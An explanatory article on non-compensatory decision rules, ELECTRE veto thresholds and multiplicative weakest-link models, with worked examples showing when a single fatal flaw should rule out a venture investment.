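# Non-compensatory decision rules and when one fundamental flaw should veto an investment

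## What makes a decision rule non-compensatory?

A decision rule is non-compensatory if some shortfalls on one criterion cannot be offset by any strength on the others. A lender who refuses every applicant with a recent bankruptcy, regardless of income, follows such a rule. Under a compensatory rule, usually a weighted score, a high income could outweigh the bankruptcy. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied both kinds of rule since the mid-twentieth century, mostly in people who choose products, diagnose patients or screen applicants.

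Investors in young companies face the same choice of rule. A venture may have a large market, a working product and an able team, but also a fatal flaw, a defect so serious that some investors would turn the venture down for that reason alone. Researchers ask three separate questions: how investors reach their decisions, which formula best predicts those decisions, and which formula best predicts whether ventures succeed. An investor may use a veto even though a weighted score predicts the investor's choices just as well, and neither may predict very well which ventures make money.

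### The weighted score and its rate of exchange

A weighted score needs a number for each criterion (psychologists often say "cue") and a weight for the criterion's importance. With scores x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the total is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

With weights wᵢ and wⱼ, one point on criterion j is worth wⱼ/wᵢ points on criterion i, whether the scores are high or low. Economists call this ratio the marginal rate of substitution.

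MacCrimmon (1968), in *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives*, a survey for the RAND Corporation, illustrated such a rate with an invented choice between weapon systems. Accuracy has a weight of 0.25 and delivery time 0.10, so one point of accuracy is worth two and a half points of delivery time. An exceptional 10 for delivery time then adds as much to the total as a below-average 4 for accuracy. MacCrimmon doubted that people can make such judgments reliably, and had a more fundamental concern about adding the scores. A system with very high explosive yield and very low accuracy gets 2.05 points from those two criteria, while a system with very high marks on both gets 4.05. The accurate system scores only about twice as high, although a large bomb that misses its target may be worth almost nothing. Rescaling the separate scores can't fix this, because the value of the yield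 depends on the accuracy. Where criteria do contribute independently, MacCrimmon considered the weighted score a very powerful method.

Suppose two ventures are each scored out of ten on market, product, team and legal position. Venture X scores 9, 9, 9 and 1, and Venture Y scores 6 on everything. With equal weights, X averages 7.0 and Y averages 6.0. X ranks higher because its nine extra points on the first three criteria outweigh the five it lacks on legal position.

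An investor who dislikes that result could put Y ahead by raising the weight on legal position above 0.375. But a heavier weight also makes good legal scores count for more. At a weight of 0.4, with the rest shared equally, a venture with a perfect legal position and a mediocre 4 on everything else scores 6.4 and beats Y. A veto penalises a very bad score without rewarding a very good one.

### Cutoffs, orders and counts

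The simplest non-compensatory rule is the conjunctive rule, which is to accept an option only if it meets the minimum on every criterion. Jedidi and Kohli (2005), in *Probabilistic Subset-Conjunctive Models for Heterogeneous Consumers*, take the definition from the psychologist Clyde Coombs, who in 1951 described behaviour in which "several attributes are required, each to a minimum degree". Coombs paired it with the disjunctive rule, under which one good enough score is sufficient for acceptance. Kohli and Jedidi (2005), in *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction*, trace the idea, which slightly predates the names, to H. M. Johnson in 1935. Robyn Dawes took up selection on several criteria in 1964. In Herbert Simon's "satisficing", the decision-maker applies the conjunctive rule and stops at the first option that meets all the minimums.

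A lexicographic rule ranks criteria instead of setting cutoffs. It compares options on the most important criterion and moves to the next only if they tie, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second. The best-known modern version is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) tested in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* on the question of which of two German cities has more people. It ranks yes/no cues by how often each one points to the right answer when the two options differ on it, and the first cue on which they differ determines the choice.

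In elimination by aspects, which Amos Tversky described in 1972, the chooser checks one criterion at a time and drops every option that misses its cutoff. The reference entry *Elimination by aspects* gives the example of a traveller who rules out all hotels with fewer than three stars, then those too far from the beach, and so on until one remains. In Tversky's model, the next aspect is selected partly at random. The order matters a good deal when the chooser stops as soon as one option remains. If the chooser applies every cutoff to every option, the survivors are exactly those that the conjunctive rule accepts, and the order affects only how much work it takes to find them.

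Tallying ignores the order and importance of cues. *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics* (Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer, 2022) defines it as counting favourable yes/no cues and comparing the count with a cutoff. Its example is a model that predicts the incumbent party will win an American presidential election if at least eight of the answers to thirteen true/false questions favour it.

Finally, a fast-and-frugal tree is a short sequence of yes/no questions, each of which can end the decision. Laura Martignon and colleagues introduced these trees in 2003. In *Fast and Frugal Trees in the Wild*, Martignon describes them as "lexicographic classifiers", meaning that they sort single cases into classes, whereas take-the-best compares two cases. Every question before the last has one early exit, and the designer chooses whether that exit leads to acceptance or rejection. Four questions in a fixed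 order therefore allow eight trees. A tree is a conjunctive rule if all its early exits lead to rejection, and a disjunctive rule if they all lead to acceptance. The other six trees have early exits of both kinds, so a strength can lead to acceptance before anyone has checked for the flaw.

The table applies the rules to the two ventures.

| Rule and setting | X (9, 9, 9, 1) | Y (6, 6, 6, 6) |
|---|---|---|
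| Weighted score, equal weights | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Conjunctive: at least 3 on every criterion | reject | accept |
| Disjunctive: at least 8 on any criterion | accept | reject |
| Lexicographic, market first | preferred | |
| Lexicographic, legal position first | | preferred |
| Elimination by aspects, starting with market of at least 7 | stays in | drops out |
| Tallying: 3 of 4 scores reach 3 | accept | accept |
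| Tallying: 4 of 4 scores reach 3 | reject | accept |
| Tree: market of 8 or more, accept at once; otherwise accept if legal position is at least 3 | accept | accept |
| Tree: legal position below 3, reject at once; otherwise accept if market is at least 5 | reject | accept |

Several non-compensatory rules favour the venture with the terrible score, so "non-compensatory" is a broader term than "veto". Evidence that investors decide lexicographically, for example, does not show that they reject ventures for a single flaw. They do so only if their rule rejects ventures that fall below a cutoff on the flawed attribute.

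### Compensation comes in degrees

Some formulas fall between the plain average and the strict cutoff. They let strong scores offset a weak one, but the lower the weak score falls, the larger the gains elsewhere must be to make up for each further point lost. The simplest is the geometric mean, which for four scores is the fourth root of their product. Y still scores 6.0, but X drops to about 5.2 and now ranks below Y. A small improvement on a criterion raises the geometric mean in inverse proportion to that criterion's score. For X, a small improvement in legal position therefore raises the mean nine times as much as an equal improvement in market, while for Y the two have the same effect.

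Strengths can still offset a weakness, up to a point. If X's legal position scored 2 instead of 1, its geometric mean would be about 6.2 and it would beat Y again. With a score of 1, even perfect tens on the other three criteria bring the mean only to about 5.6. An investor who requires a geometric mean of 6 can accept a 2 if the other scores are high enough, but never a 1. A score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. The geometric mean is also closely related to a model in which success requires several things to go right together, which may be a reason to take single flaws seriously.

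Hillel Einhorn (1970) used nonlinear functions of this general kind to approximate the conjunctive and disjunctive rules, and found that they fitted certain decision data better than the linear model did. The usual approximation to the conjunctive rule raises each score to a power and multiplies the results. The geometric mean is the case in which all the powers are equal. Ganzach and Czaczkes (1995) write in *On detecting nonlinear noncompensatory judgment strategies* that Einhorn's two functions became the usual tools for detecting such strategies in people's judgments. These tools detect a curve in the data. A good fit suggests that low scores weigh more than high ones, but it doesn't show whether the judge had a firm cutoff in mind.

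Even a simple average can contain an unintended veto. If a fund scores ventures from 0 to 10 on four equally weighted criteria and requires an average of 8, a venture with a 1 on any criterion cannot average more than 7.75. The fund has in effect set a minimum score of 2 on each criterion. If the required average were 7, there would be no such minimum. Whether a scoring system is compensatory in practice therefore depends on its scale and pass mark as well as its formula. Formal methods for ranking options can also include an explicit veto threshold, separate from the score.

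### Two facts about pass/fail criteria

Many screening forms ask only whether a venture passes each criterion, and on such data the line between vetoes and weighted sums becomes surprisingly thin. Write 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and suppose there are eight criteria. The instruction "all eight must pass" is the same rule as "the number of passes must reach eight", because eight ones are the only way to get a total of eight. Kohli and Jedidi state the general case. With m criteria, an option is acceptable if

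x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ ≥ t

If an option must pass at least t of m criteria, setting t at 1 gives the disjunctive rule, setting it at m gives the conjunctive rule, and the values in between give subset-conjunctive rules. A veto on every criterion is therefore the strictest form of tallying, so a study that compares "tallying" with "veto" on pass/fail data may be comparing two cutoffs on the same count.

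A weighted sum can also reproduce a veto on only one criterion. Suppose an investment must pass on legal position and on at least two of the other three criteria. A weight of 3 for legal position and 1 for each of the others, with a cutoff of 5, produces exactly those decisions. An investment that fails on legal position scores at most 3, so it is always rejected.

A weighted sum of yes/no criteria becomes a lexicographic rule when the weights fall steeply enough. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, a venture that passes only the most important criterion scores 8, while a venture that fails it and passes everything else scores 7. The same holds further down the list, since 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1. Martignon and Hoffrage (2002), in *Fast, frugal, and fit*, proved that when each weight exceeds the sum of all the weights after it, a linear rule on yes/no cues makes the same choices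 as take-the-best. This may not hold for graded scores. On a ten-point scale with the same weights, a venture scoring 5, 9, 9 and 9 gets 103 points and beats a venture that gets 90, even though the second venture is better on the most important criterion.

In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek (2013) fitted linear rules to 51 datasets from fields including medicine, business and sport. After the data were converted to yes/no form, on average only 17 percent of the fitted rules in a dataset had weights steep enough to guarantee lexicographic choices. Yet in the median dataset, the first cue that separated two objects led to the same choice as the full linear rule 96 percent of the time, and 85 percent of the time on the original numeric data. Compensation was therefore usually possible but seldom changed the choice. These percentages do not carry over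 to investment screening, because Şimşek studied choices between two objects, not decisions to accept or reject one. They do suggest that two rules with very different logic can agree on most cases, which makes them hard to distinguish from a record of past decisions.

Kohli and Jedidi ran into this difficulty with cell samples from 569 patients, 212 of whom had malignant breast tumours. A model that required two of seven warning signs fitted the diagnoses about as well as a logistic regression, which is compensatory. But the models disagree sharply about a sample with low values on two characteristics that carry great weight in the regression and high values on everything else. The regression puts the probability of cancer at 0.16 percent, and the two-of-seven model puts it above one half. No patient had that profile, so the data could not show which model was right. Research on investors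 has the same problem with profiles like that of venture X, excellent in three places and terrible in one. The rules disagree most on such profiles, and a sample may contain few of them.

### False acceptances, false rejections and the trouble with accuracy

A screening rule can produce a false acceptance, where the investor takes a venture that fails, or a false rejection, where the investor turns down a venture that would have succeeded. Sensitivity is the share of would-be successes that the rule accepts, and specificity is the share of would-be failures that it rejects. The base rate is the share of candidates before screening that would succeed.

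Martignon, Erickson and Viale (2022), in *Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction*, explain these terms with a medical test and 1,000 imaginary patients. The same counts can describe 1,000 imaginary ventures, 10 of which would succeed. The rule has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent.

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
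| Accepted | 8 | 99 (false acceptances) | 107 |
| Rejected | 2 (false rejections) | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The rule decides 899 of 1,000 cases correctly, an accuracy of 89.9 percent. An investor who rejected every venture unseen would be right 990 times, or 99 percent, but would never find a success. The screening rule raises the share of successes from 1 percent among all candidates to about 7.5 percent among those accepted. When most candidates fail, accuracy mostly measures how often a rule rejects candidates, which makes any strict veto look better than it is.

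The same table shows how a rule with high sensitivity can still fill a portfolio with failures. Martignon and colleagues recount a study by David Eddy in which doctors assumed that a patient's chance of being ill after a positive test was close to the test's sensitivity, even for rare diseases. That chance also depends on the base rate. If 100 of the 1,000 ventures would succeed instead of 10, the same rule would accept 80 successes and 90 failures, so nearly half of its picks would succeed. Results from one pool of ventures therefore may not hold in a pool with a different base rate.

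Adding a veto to an existing rule can remove ventures from the accepted set but can't add any, so false acceptances fall or stay the same, and false rejections rise or stay the same. The size of the change depends partly on how reliably the investor can judge each criterion. Suppose a sound venture has a 95 percent chance of passing each of eight criteria, and the errors are independent, as Kohli and Jedidi assume in their probabilistic version of the rule. Its chance of passing all eight is 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent, which rises to about 94 percent if the investor tolerates one fail. A weak venture with a 70 percent chance on each criterion passes all eight about 6 percent of the time, and is accepted about 26 percent of the time if one fail is tolerated. If one overall impression colours all eight judgments, the errors will tend to occur together, and requiring a pass on every criterion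 will reject fewer sound ventures than it would with independent errors.

Neither rule is always better, because a false acceptance and a false rejection may not be equally harmful. Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, credits Einhorn with showing that the conjunctive model suits decisions in which false acceptances cause large losses. A lender faces such decisions, because a good loan earns a little interest while a bad one can lose the whole principal. An equity investor can lose only the stake by accepting a bad venture, but may miss a return of many times that amount by rejecting a good one.

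## How can a veto be built into a scoring system?

The best-known method that combines weights with a veto is ELECTRE. In the mid-1960s, a team at the consultancy SEMA was working on how firms could choose new activities and ran into trouble with a weighted sum. The team called in the operations researcher Bernard Roy, and together they devised ELECTRE, which they first applied in 1965. The name is a French acronym for "elimination and choice translating reality", and it now covers a family of methods for choosing, ranking and sorting options.

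### The outranking test

ELECTRE keeps the weights but treats them more like numbers of votes than multipliers for scores. To test whether option a "outranks" option b, meaning roughly that a is at least as good overall, the analyst makes two checks.

1. Concordance: add up the weights of the criteria on which a is at least as good as b. If all the weights sum to 1, this total must reach a cutoff, λ, usually set between 0.5 and 1.
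2. Discordance: look at the criteria on which a is worse. If a trails b by more than the veto threshold on any of them, a does not outrank b, however high the concordance.

*A theoretical look at ordinal classification methods based on reference sets* (Fernández, Navarro and Solares, 2021) gives an example with four equally weighted criteria and a concordance cutoff of 0.75. Only the fourth criterion has a veto threshold, which is 3. One option scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and the other scores 1, 4, 4, 7. Each is at least as good as the other on three of the four criteria, so each reaches the cutoff and would outrank the other if there were no veto. But the even option trails by three points on the fourth criterion, so the veto stops it from outranking the uneven one. The uneven option trails by three points only on the first criterion, which has no veto, so it still outranks the even option.

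In this case a shortfall equal to the threshold triggers the veto, while in simpler versions of ELECTRE the shortfall has to exceed it. On a form with whole-number scores, the shortfall will often equal the threshold, so the user has to decide in advance whether that triggers the veto.

The veto in this test depends on which option a venture is compared with. Take ventures X (9, 9, 9, 1) and Y (6, 6, 6, 6) again, with equal weights, a cutoff of 0.7 and a veto threshold of 4. X wins on three criteria but trails by five points on legal position, so it does not outrank Y. Y wins only on legal position, so it does not outrank X either, and the two are "incomparable". Against a rival with a legal score of 2, X would face no veto. An investor who wants an absolute floor needs to compare each venture with a fixed standard.

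A practical advantage of the test for investors is that the criteria don't need a common scale, so the analyst never has to decide how many points of team quality a patent is worth. *An Overview of ELECTRE Methods and their Recent Extensions* lists this among the methods' characteristic features.

### A graded veto

A veto that switches on at a single point is crude when the scores are imprecise, so ELECTRE III lets opposition build up gradually. *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models* (Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot, 2020) gives the definition, which uses three thresholds for each criterion. Let s be the number of points by which a trails b on a criterion.

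- Up to the indifference threshold q, the criterion still counts fully towards concordance.
- Between q and the preference threshold p, its contribution falls in a straight line to zero.
- Beyond p, the criterion begins to count against a. Its discordance is d = (s − p) / (v − p), which rises from 0 at p to 1 at the veto threshold v.

The credibility of the claim that a outranks b is then

σ(a, b) = c × ∏ (1 − dᵢ) / (1 − c)

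where c is the concordance and the product runs only over criteria whose discordance exceeds c. Opposition on one criterion therefore has no effect until it is stronger than the overall support. If any discordance reaches 1, the credibility is zero. Otherwise a outranks b if the credibility reaches λ.

Bouyssou and colleagues use three equally weighted criteria, with q = 1, p = 2, v = 4 and λ = 0.6, and compare options with a minimum standard of (8, 7, 5). The first, second and last rows of the table are their cases, and the other two are calculated with the same formula.

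| Option | Shortfall on third criterion | Concordance | Discordance on third criterion | Credibility | Meets the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 6, 2) | 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | yes |
| (7, 6, 1.5) | 3.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 | no |
| (10, 10, 1.5) | 3.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 | no |
| (7, 6, 1) | 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0 | no |
| (7, 5.5, 3.5) | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | yes |

Scores of 10 on the first two criteria don't help an option that scores 1.5 on the third, because the first two already count in full at 7 and 6.

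The graded veto still produces a sharp cutoff, because the final answer is yes or no. With these settings, the cutoff is a shortfall of 3.4 points, below the nominal veto threshold of 4. It also depends on how much support the option has on other criteria. If there were ten equally weighted criteria and nine fully supported the option, the cutoff would rise to about 3.87. Broader support therefore lets an option pass with a slightly worse flaw, but a shortfall of 4 or more always rules it out.

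### Sorting against a fixed standard

ELECTRE TRI, which Yu introduced in 1992, compares each option with a fixed profile of scores instead of with its rivals. Denis Bouyssou and Thierry Marchant published an axiomatic analysis of a simpler relative in 2007, under the name non-compensatory sorting. With two classes, acceptable and unacceptable, the user has to supply

- a pass level on each criterion;
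- a list of "sufficient coalitions", the sets of criteria on which a pass is enough for acceptance;
- if wanted, a veto level on each criterion, somewhere below the pass level.

An option is acceptable if it passes on a sufficient coalition of criteria and no score lies below its criterion's veto level. Each criterion has three zones: a pass, a tolerable fail and a fatal fail. Only the zone matters, so an excellent score counts the same as a bare pass, and a tolerable fail can worsen without effect until it falls below the veto level.

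Weights and a cutoff can often, but not always, replace the list of coalitions. Suppose an investor accepts ventures that pass on market and product, or on team and legal position, but no other pair is enough. If both of those pairs reach the cutoff, the four weights add up to at least twice the cutoff. The same four weights can be split into market plus team and product plus legal position, so at least one of these pairs must also reach the cutoff. Neither pair is enough for this investor, so no set of weights can reproduce the rule.

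### Finding the thresholds

*Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023) argues that asking people directly for their weights is bad practice, because a weight has different meanings in a weighted sum and in ELECTRE. It is better to describe a concrete option, real or invented, and ask which class it belongs to.

Ersek Uyanık illustrates this with an imagined interview. A student who likes car rallies is choosing among 14 second-hand cars, judging them on cost, acceleration (seconds to cover a kilometre from a standing start), pick-up in traffic, brakes and road-holding. For each criterion, the student first names a clearly satisfactory level and a clearly unsatisfactory one, such as 16,000 and 19,000 euros for cost. Further questions establish which combinations of satisfactory criteria are enough to make a car good. It must be satisfactory on cost,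 on at least one performance criterion (acceleration or pick-up) and on at least one safety criterion (brakes or road-holding).

The analyst then finds each pass level by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For price, the analyst asks whether a car would be good if it had satisfactory acceleration and brakes but was unsatisfactory on the rest. The answer is yes at 17,500 euros, no at 18,250 and yes at 17,875. No car on the list is priced between 17,875 and 18,250, so they settle on 18,000.

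The interview also leads to a second kind of veto. Cost belongs to every sufficient coalition, so a car that misses the pass level on cost is rejected without a separate veto level. Five of the 14 cars cost more than 18,000 euros, and that alone rules them out. An investor who calls a criterion indispensable may mean this stricter rule, under which any failure on the criterion rules out an investment, or may mean that only a very bad failure does.

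The number of questions grows quickly with the number of criteria. Four criteria allow 168 possible lists of sufficient coalitions, and seven allow more than two trillion. For six criteria, the Ersek Uyanık method that needs the fewest questions in the worst case may still need 35, about as many as a decision-maker will tolerate. The full ELECTRE TRI method needs even more from the user, with 41 parameters for eight criteria and two classes, including 24 indifference, preference and veto thresholds.

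Analysts therefore often infer the parameters from past decisions. *An efficient SAT formulation for learning multiple criteria non-compensatory sorting rules* (Belahcène, Labreuche and colleagues, 2017) turns sorted examples into a logic problem for a standard solver. If any combination of pass levels and coalitions reproduces every example, the solver will find one. The method assumes that the examples contain no mistakes, and it doesn't include veto levels. With few examples, many models usually fit. Veto levels are probably the hardest parameters to infer, since past decisions may include few profiles like X's.

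Fernández and colleagues report that some critics doubt that real classes have boundaries anyone could name. One answer is to describe each class by typical members instead. Barbati, Figueira and colleagues (2018) did this for building projects in the historic centre of Naples in *A multiple criteria methodology for prioritizing and selecting portfolios of urban projects*. Experts and analysts set the veto thresholds together, and the team later varied the weights and vetoes to see whether the recommended set of projects changed.

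### The edge of a hard threshold

In the car example, the pass level for acceleration came out at 28.8 seconds, and three cars qualified as good. One of them, A12, cost 15,980 euros and passed on everything except acceleration, where it took 29.6 seconds. Ersek Uyanık then supposes that the student sees this result, finds 29.6 seconds too slow and adds a veto at 29.5 seconds, which removes A12 from the good cars.

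The car's acceleration time of 29.6 seconds exceeds the veto level of 29.5 by about a third of one percent, so no reduction in price can bring it back. Another car, A3, costs almost 1,000 euros more and also fails the pass level for acceleration, but it remains a good car because its time of 29.0 seconds does not trigger the veto.

The student chose this veto after seeing which car it would remove. Any level from 29.0 to just under 29.6 would have had the same effect on these 14 cars, so there is no reason in the list to prefer 29.5 to 29.1, although the next car might fall between them. Revising a veto this way is legitimate when the aim is to describe what the student wants, but it is a poor way to show that the veto predicts anything. If an investor sets a threshold just above the score of a venture that failed, the threshold will appear to explain that failure because it was chosen to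 exclude that venture, so only new ventures can test it.

An easy safeguard is to run the sorting at both ends of each threshold's plausible range and recheck any option whose class changes. With a range of 29.3 to 29.7 seconds, A12 would be the only car to recheck.

### What "non-compensatory" means formally

Peter Fishburn gave the strict definition of a non-compensatory preference in 1976. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) restates that a preference between two options is non-compensatory if it depends only on which criteria favour each option, not on the size of the differences. If one venture beats another on market and team but loses on legal position, it makes no difference whether it loses by one point or nine.

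By this definition, a veto threshold is not non-compensatory, because it depends on the size of a difference. The definition fits methods that only count wins, such as the Copeland score. An option's Copeland score is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, and the option that is better on more criteria wins each pair. X beats Y by three criteria to one, and would still win if its legal score were zero.

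In their review of methods for national wellbeing indices, da Silva Vieira and colleagues object that a country with a disastrous result on one indicator can still win most of its comparisons. Comparing options criterion by criterion therefore does not by itself protect against a critical shortfall. The objection applies to Copeland scores and similar methods, but not to ELECTRE with a veto threshold, so anyone who wants a veto has to add one explicitly.

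Where the veto is added also matters. One option is to set every score below the minimum to zero before combining the scores. This works with a geometric mean, because a single zero makes the overall score zero, but not with an ordinary average. Changing X's legal score from 1 to 0 lowers its average only from 7.0 to 6.75, which is still higher than Y's.

Bouyssou and colleagues start from accept/reject decisions instead of pairwise preferences. Their central condition, linearity, requires that if two acceptable ventures swap their scores on one criterion, such as market, at least one of them remains acceptable. In effect, the possible scores on each criterion must have one order from worse to better, regardless of the venture's other scores.

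They prove that, for a finite set of options, any set of decisions that satisfies linearity fits an ELECTRE-type model, provided the model may use as many profiles as necessary. A weighted score with a pass mark also satisfies linearity, so a supposedly non-compensatory model can reproduce the score's decisions exactly.

In the worked example above, with scores in half-point steps, an option meets the standard of (8, 7, 5) exactly when it meets every minimum on at least one of six lists, among them (7, 6, 2), (7, 4, 4) and (7, 5.5, 3.5). The model is therefore a set of alternative conjunctive rules. The veto appears as a floor common to all of them, because every list requires at least 2 on the third criterion. Without the veto, one list would be (7, 6, 0). The way to tell whether an accept/reject rule contains a veto is to look for such a floor, not to rely on the name of the method. The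 number of lists also grows quickly, to 12 in a version of the example with two profiles, or 192 if scores in that version move in steps of a tenth.

### Cycles and rank reversals

Outranking can go round in circles. Suppose three ventures score as follows on three equally weighted criteria, with a concordance cutoff of 0.6.

| Venture | Market | Product | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 3 |
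| B | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Venture A beats B on market and product, B beats C on market and team, and C beats A on product and team. These results form a cycle, so no venture comes first. A veto threshold of 5 removes the cycle, because the loser in each pair leads by six points on its best criterion. But it also makes all three ventures incomparable, so the investor still has no ranking.

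The same ventures show a rank reversal. With all three in the pool and no veto, their Copeland scores are tied. If C withdraws, A ranks above B, although neither has changed. Evangelos Triantaphyllou and a co-author reported in 2008 that some ELECTRE methods produce such irregularities. Critics regard them as a sign that a method is flawed.

One reply is that a reversal need not be an error. Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that people's preferences can be intransitive, and a method that represents them accurately may reproduce the cycles. This is little help to a fund that must choose between A and B.

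A better answer is to sort options into classes. Ersek Uyanık points out that ELECTRE TRI avoids the difficulties of intransitive rankings because it compares each option only with the class profiles. Whether A is acceptable therefore doesn't depend on whether C is in the pool. But sorting doesn't rank the options within the acceptable class, and a fund may find more acceptable ventures than it can afford. In Naples, Barbati and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the set of projects that contained as many high-priority ones as the budget and other constraints allowed. *Electre-Score* (2019) instead derives a score for each option from outranking comparisons that include veto thresholds.

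### Gates first, then a score

The simplest combination needs no outranking. The investor chooses some criteria as gates, each with a minimum g, and accepts a venture if

xⱼ ≥ gⱼ for every gate j, and w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ T

where T is the pass mark. If money is short, the investor ranks the ventures that clear the gates by their weighted scores. Multi-Criteria Mapping, an interview method that da Silva Vieira and colleagues describe, works much like this. Each participant gives every option a pessimistic and an optimistic score on each criterion, which produces a weighted sum with a range, and may also set thresholds that exclude an option altogether.

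With fixed gates and weights, this rule cannot produce cycles, and adding a venture never changes the order of the others. But it makes the strong assumption that a flaw cannot be offset if it scores below the minimum and is just an ordinary low score otherwise. With a gate of 3 on legal position and equal weights, a venture with three nines and a legal score of 2.9 is rejected. At 3.0 it averages 7.5 and ranks ahead of Y. The investor must therefore be able to measure legal position accurately near 3, and scores must be reported honestly. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues warn that excluding countries from an index encourages some to miss a threshold on purpose. Founders have the opposite incentive, to push a gated score just above the minimum.

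The rule also gives no basis for choosing among ventures that fail a gate. If every venture fails, the result is no investment, which suits an investor who can wait for the next batch but not a buyer who must pick something. A gate applies regardless of everything else about the deal, including the price, so an investor who uses one assumes that no valuation is low enough to make up for the flaw.

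## Why might one flaw sink an otherwise strong venture?

No valuation is low enough to make up for a flaw that leaves a venture almost no chance of succeeding. A single flaw can do that to an otherwise excellent business only if its parts depend on one another. If each part contributed separately, the strong parts would still be worth having when one failed.

### Adding, multiplying and the weakest link

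Most quantitative research on new ventures assumes that each factor contributes separately to the outcome. Linder, Ghosh Moulick and Lechner (2022), in *Necessary Conditions and Theory-Method Compatibility in Quantitative Entrepreneurship Research*, point out that linear regression, the usual tool, adds up the effects of its variables, so a strength in one can offset a weakness in another. They give the example of a Formula One car whose powerful engine makes up for its weight.

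The best-known alternative is to multiply. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the components whose malfunction in the cold made the space shuttle Challenger explode. In the model, a product requires n tasks, and its expected value is proportional to

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the average share of the product's maximum value that remains after one worker performs one task. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5 percent chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5 percent of its value. Kremer assumes that mistakes in different tasks are independent. Halving q in two tasks cuts output by 75 percent, however well workers do everything else. Kremer applies the same logic to whole companies, which can fail because of bad marketing even if their design, manufacturing and accounting are excellent.

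In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) studied goods that a community provides together. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contribution, as when each member looks after one link of a chain, so each member "has a veto on the total". Under the opposite, best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

We can compare the rules by treating the scores of ventures X and Y as probabilities, so that a 9 means a 90 percent chance that the part of the business being scored will work.

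| Rule | X (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1) | Y (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | X with its flaw raised to 0.2 | X with one strength raised to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Product | 0.073 | 0.130 | 0.146 | 0.081 |
| Weakest link | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best shot | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Y scores higher than X under the product, as it did under the geometric mean, and improving the weakest part again raises the score most. Y also scores higher under the weakest-link rule, but improving a strength does not raise the score under that rule.

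Multiplying the scores also means that a flaw reduces the chance of success more in a strong venture than in a mediocre one. With a fourth score of 0.9, X would have a 66 percent chance of success, so the flaw lowers its chance by 58 percentage points. The same flaw in a venture with 0.6 on the other three parts lowers its chance by 17 points, because that chance was smaller to begin with. Kremer uses this property to explain why firms with skilled workers in most jobs bid the most for a skilled worker in the last one.

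Another weakness of an average is that it depends on how finely the form divides the business. If an investor splits each of X's three strong criteria into three and gives each new one a 9, the flaw becomes one criterion in ten, and the average rises from 7.0 to 8.2 although the venture hasn't changed. The product stays the same if the investor splits each probability into parts that multiply to the original. Kremer notes that a waiter's work can count as one task with a q of 0.97, or as three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the bill) with a q of about 0.99 each.

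Kremer's evidence for the multiplicative model is a set of broad economic patterns. For example, secretaries tend to earn more in firms where their colleagues do. These patterns don't concern the success of new ventures, and Kremer concedes that each may have other causes. Lazear's *Entrepreneurship* (2002) is more relevant. It proposes that entrepreneurs are jacks-of-all-trades, competent in many skills but not necessarily excellent in any, and in its model a founder's income depends on their weakest skill. But the theory explains who starts a business, so it supports the weakest-link rule only indirectly.

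Real ventures probably follow a mix of these rules. Linder and colleagues separate a "license-to-play", such as the banking licence a new bank needs, from a "license-to-win", such as a better engine than the competition's. Without a banking licence the outcome is zero, as when any number is multiplied by zero, but a bank gains nothing from exceeding the requirements. Improving a license-to-win keeps raising the odds of success, and one such advantage can make up for the lack of another.

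A helpful condition is easily mistaken for a necessary one. Linder and colleagues describe a first round of venture capital as necessary for a start-up's later success, although many companies grow without any. By their own definition, one company that succeeded without venture capital is enough to refute the claim.

### When no strength is enough

Suppose that success requires every part of a venture to work, and that part i works with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The chance of success is then

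P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ ≤ pᵢ

because none of the other factors can exceed 1. If success pays at most V and failure pays nothing, the expected payoff is at most pᵢV. An investment that costs I therefore loses money on average, whatever its other strengths, if

pᵢ < I / V

If the largest plausible payoff is 10 times the stake, an investment loses money on average when its chance of success is below 10 percent. If the largest plausible payoff is 100 times the stake, that threshold is 1 percent. For example, a start-up might need to win a lawsuit to survive and have a 5 percent chance of winning. With a tenfold payoff, the investor gets back at most half the stake on average, even if everything else about the company is perfect. With a hundredfold payoff, the average could be as high as five times the stake.

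The bound holds even if the parts are not independent, because the chance that all of them work cannot exceed the chance that any particular one works. If the same good or bad luck affects every part, P can be as high as the smallest pᵢ, which is the weakest-link rule again. Independence affects only how far P falls below the smallest pᵢ.

The ceiling assumes that nothing else can go wrong. When other parts are also uncertain, the investor should require a higher pᵢ, as the table shows for a venture with four parts.

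| Chance that each of the other three parts works | Reject below, tenfold payoff | Reject below, hundredfold payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 90% | 13.7% | 1.4% |
| 60% | 46.3% | 4.6% |

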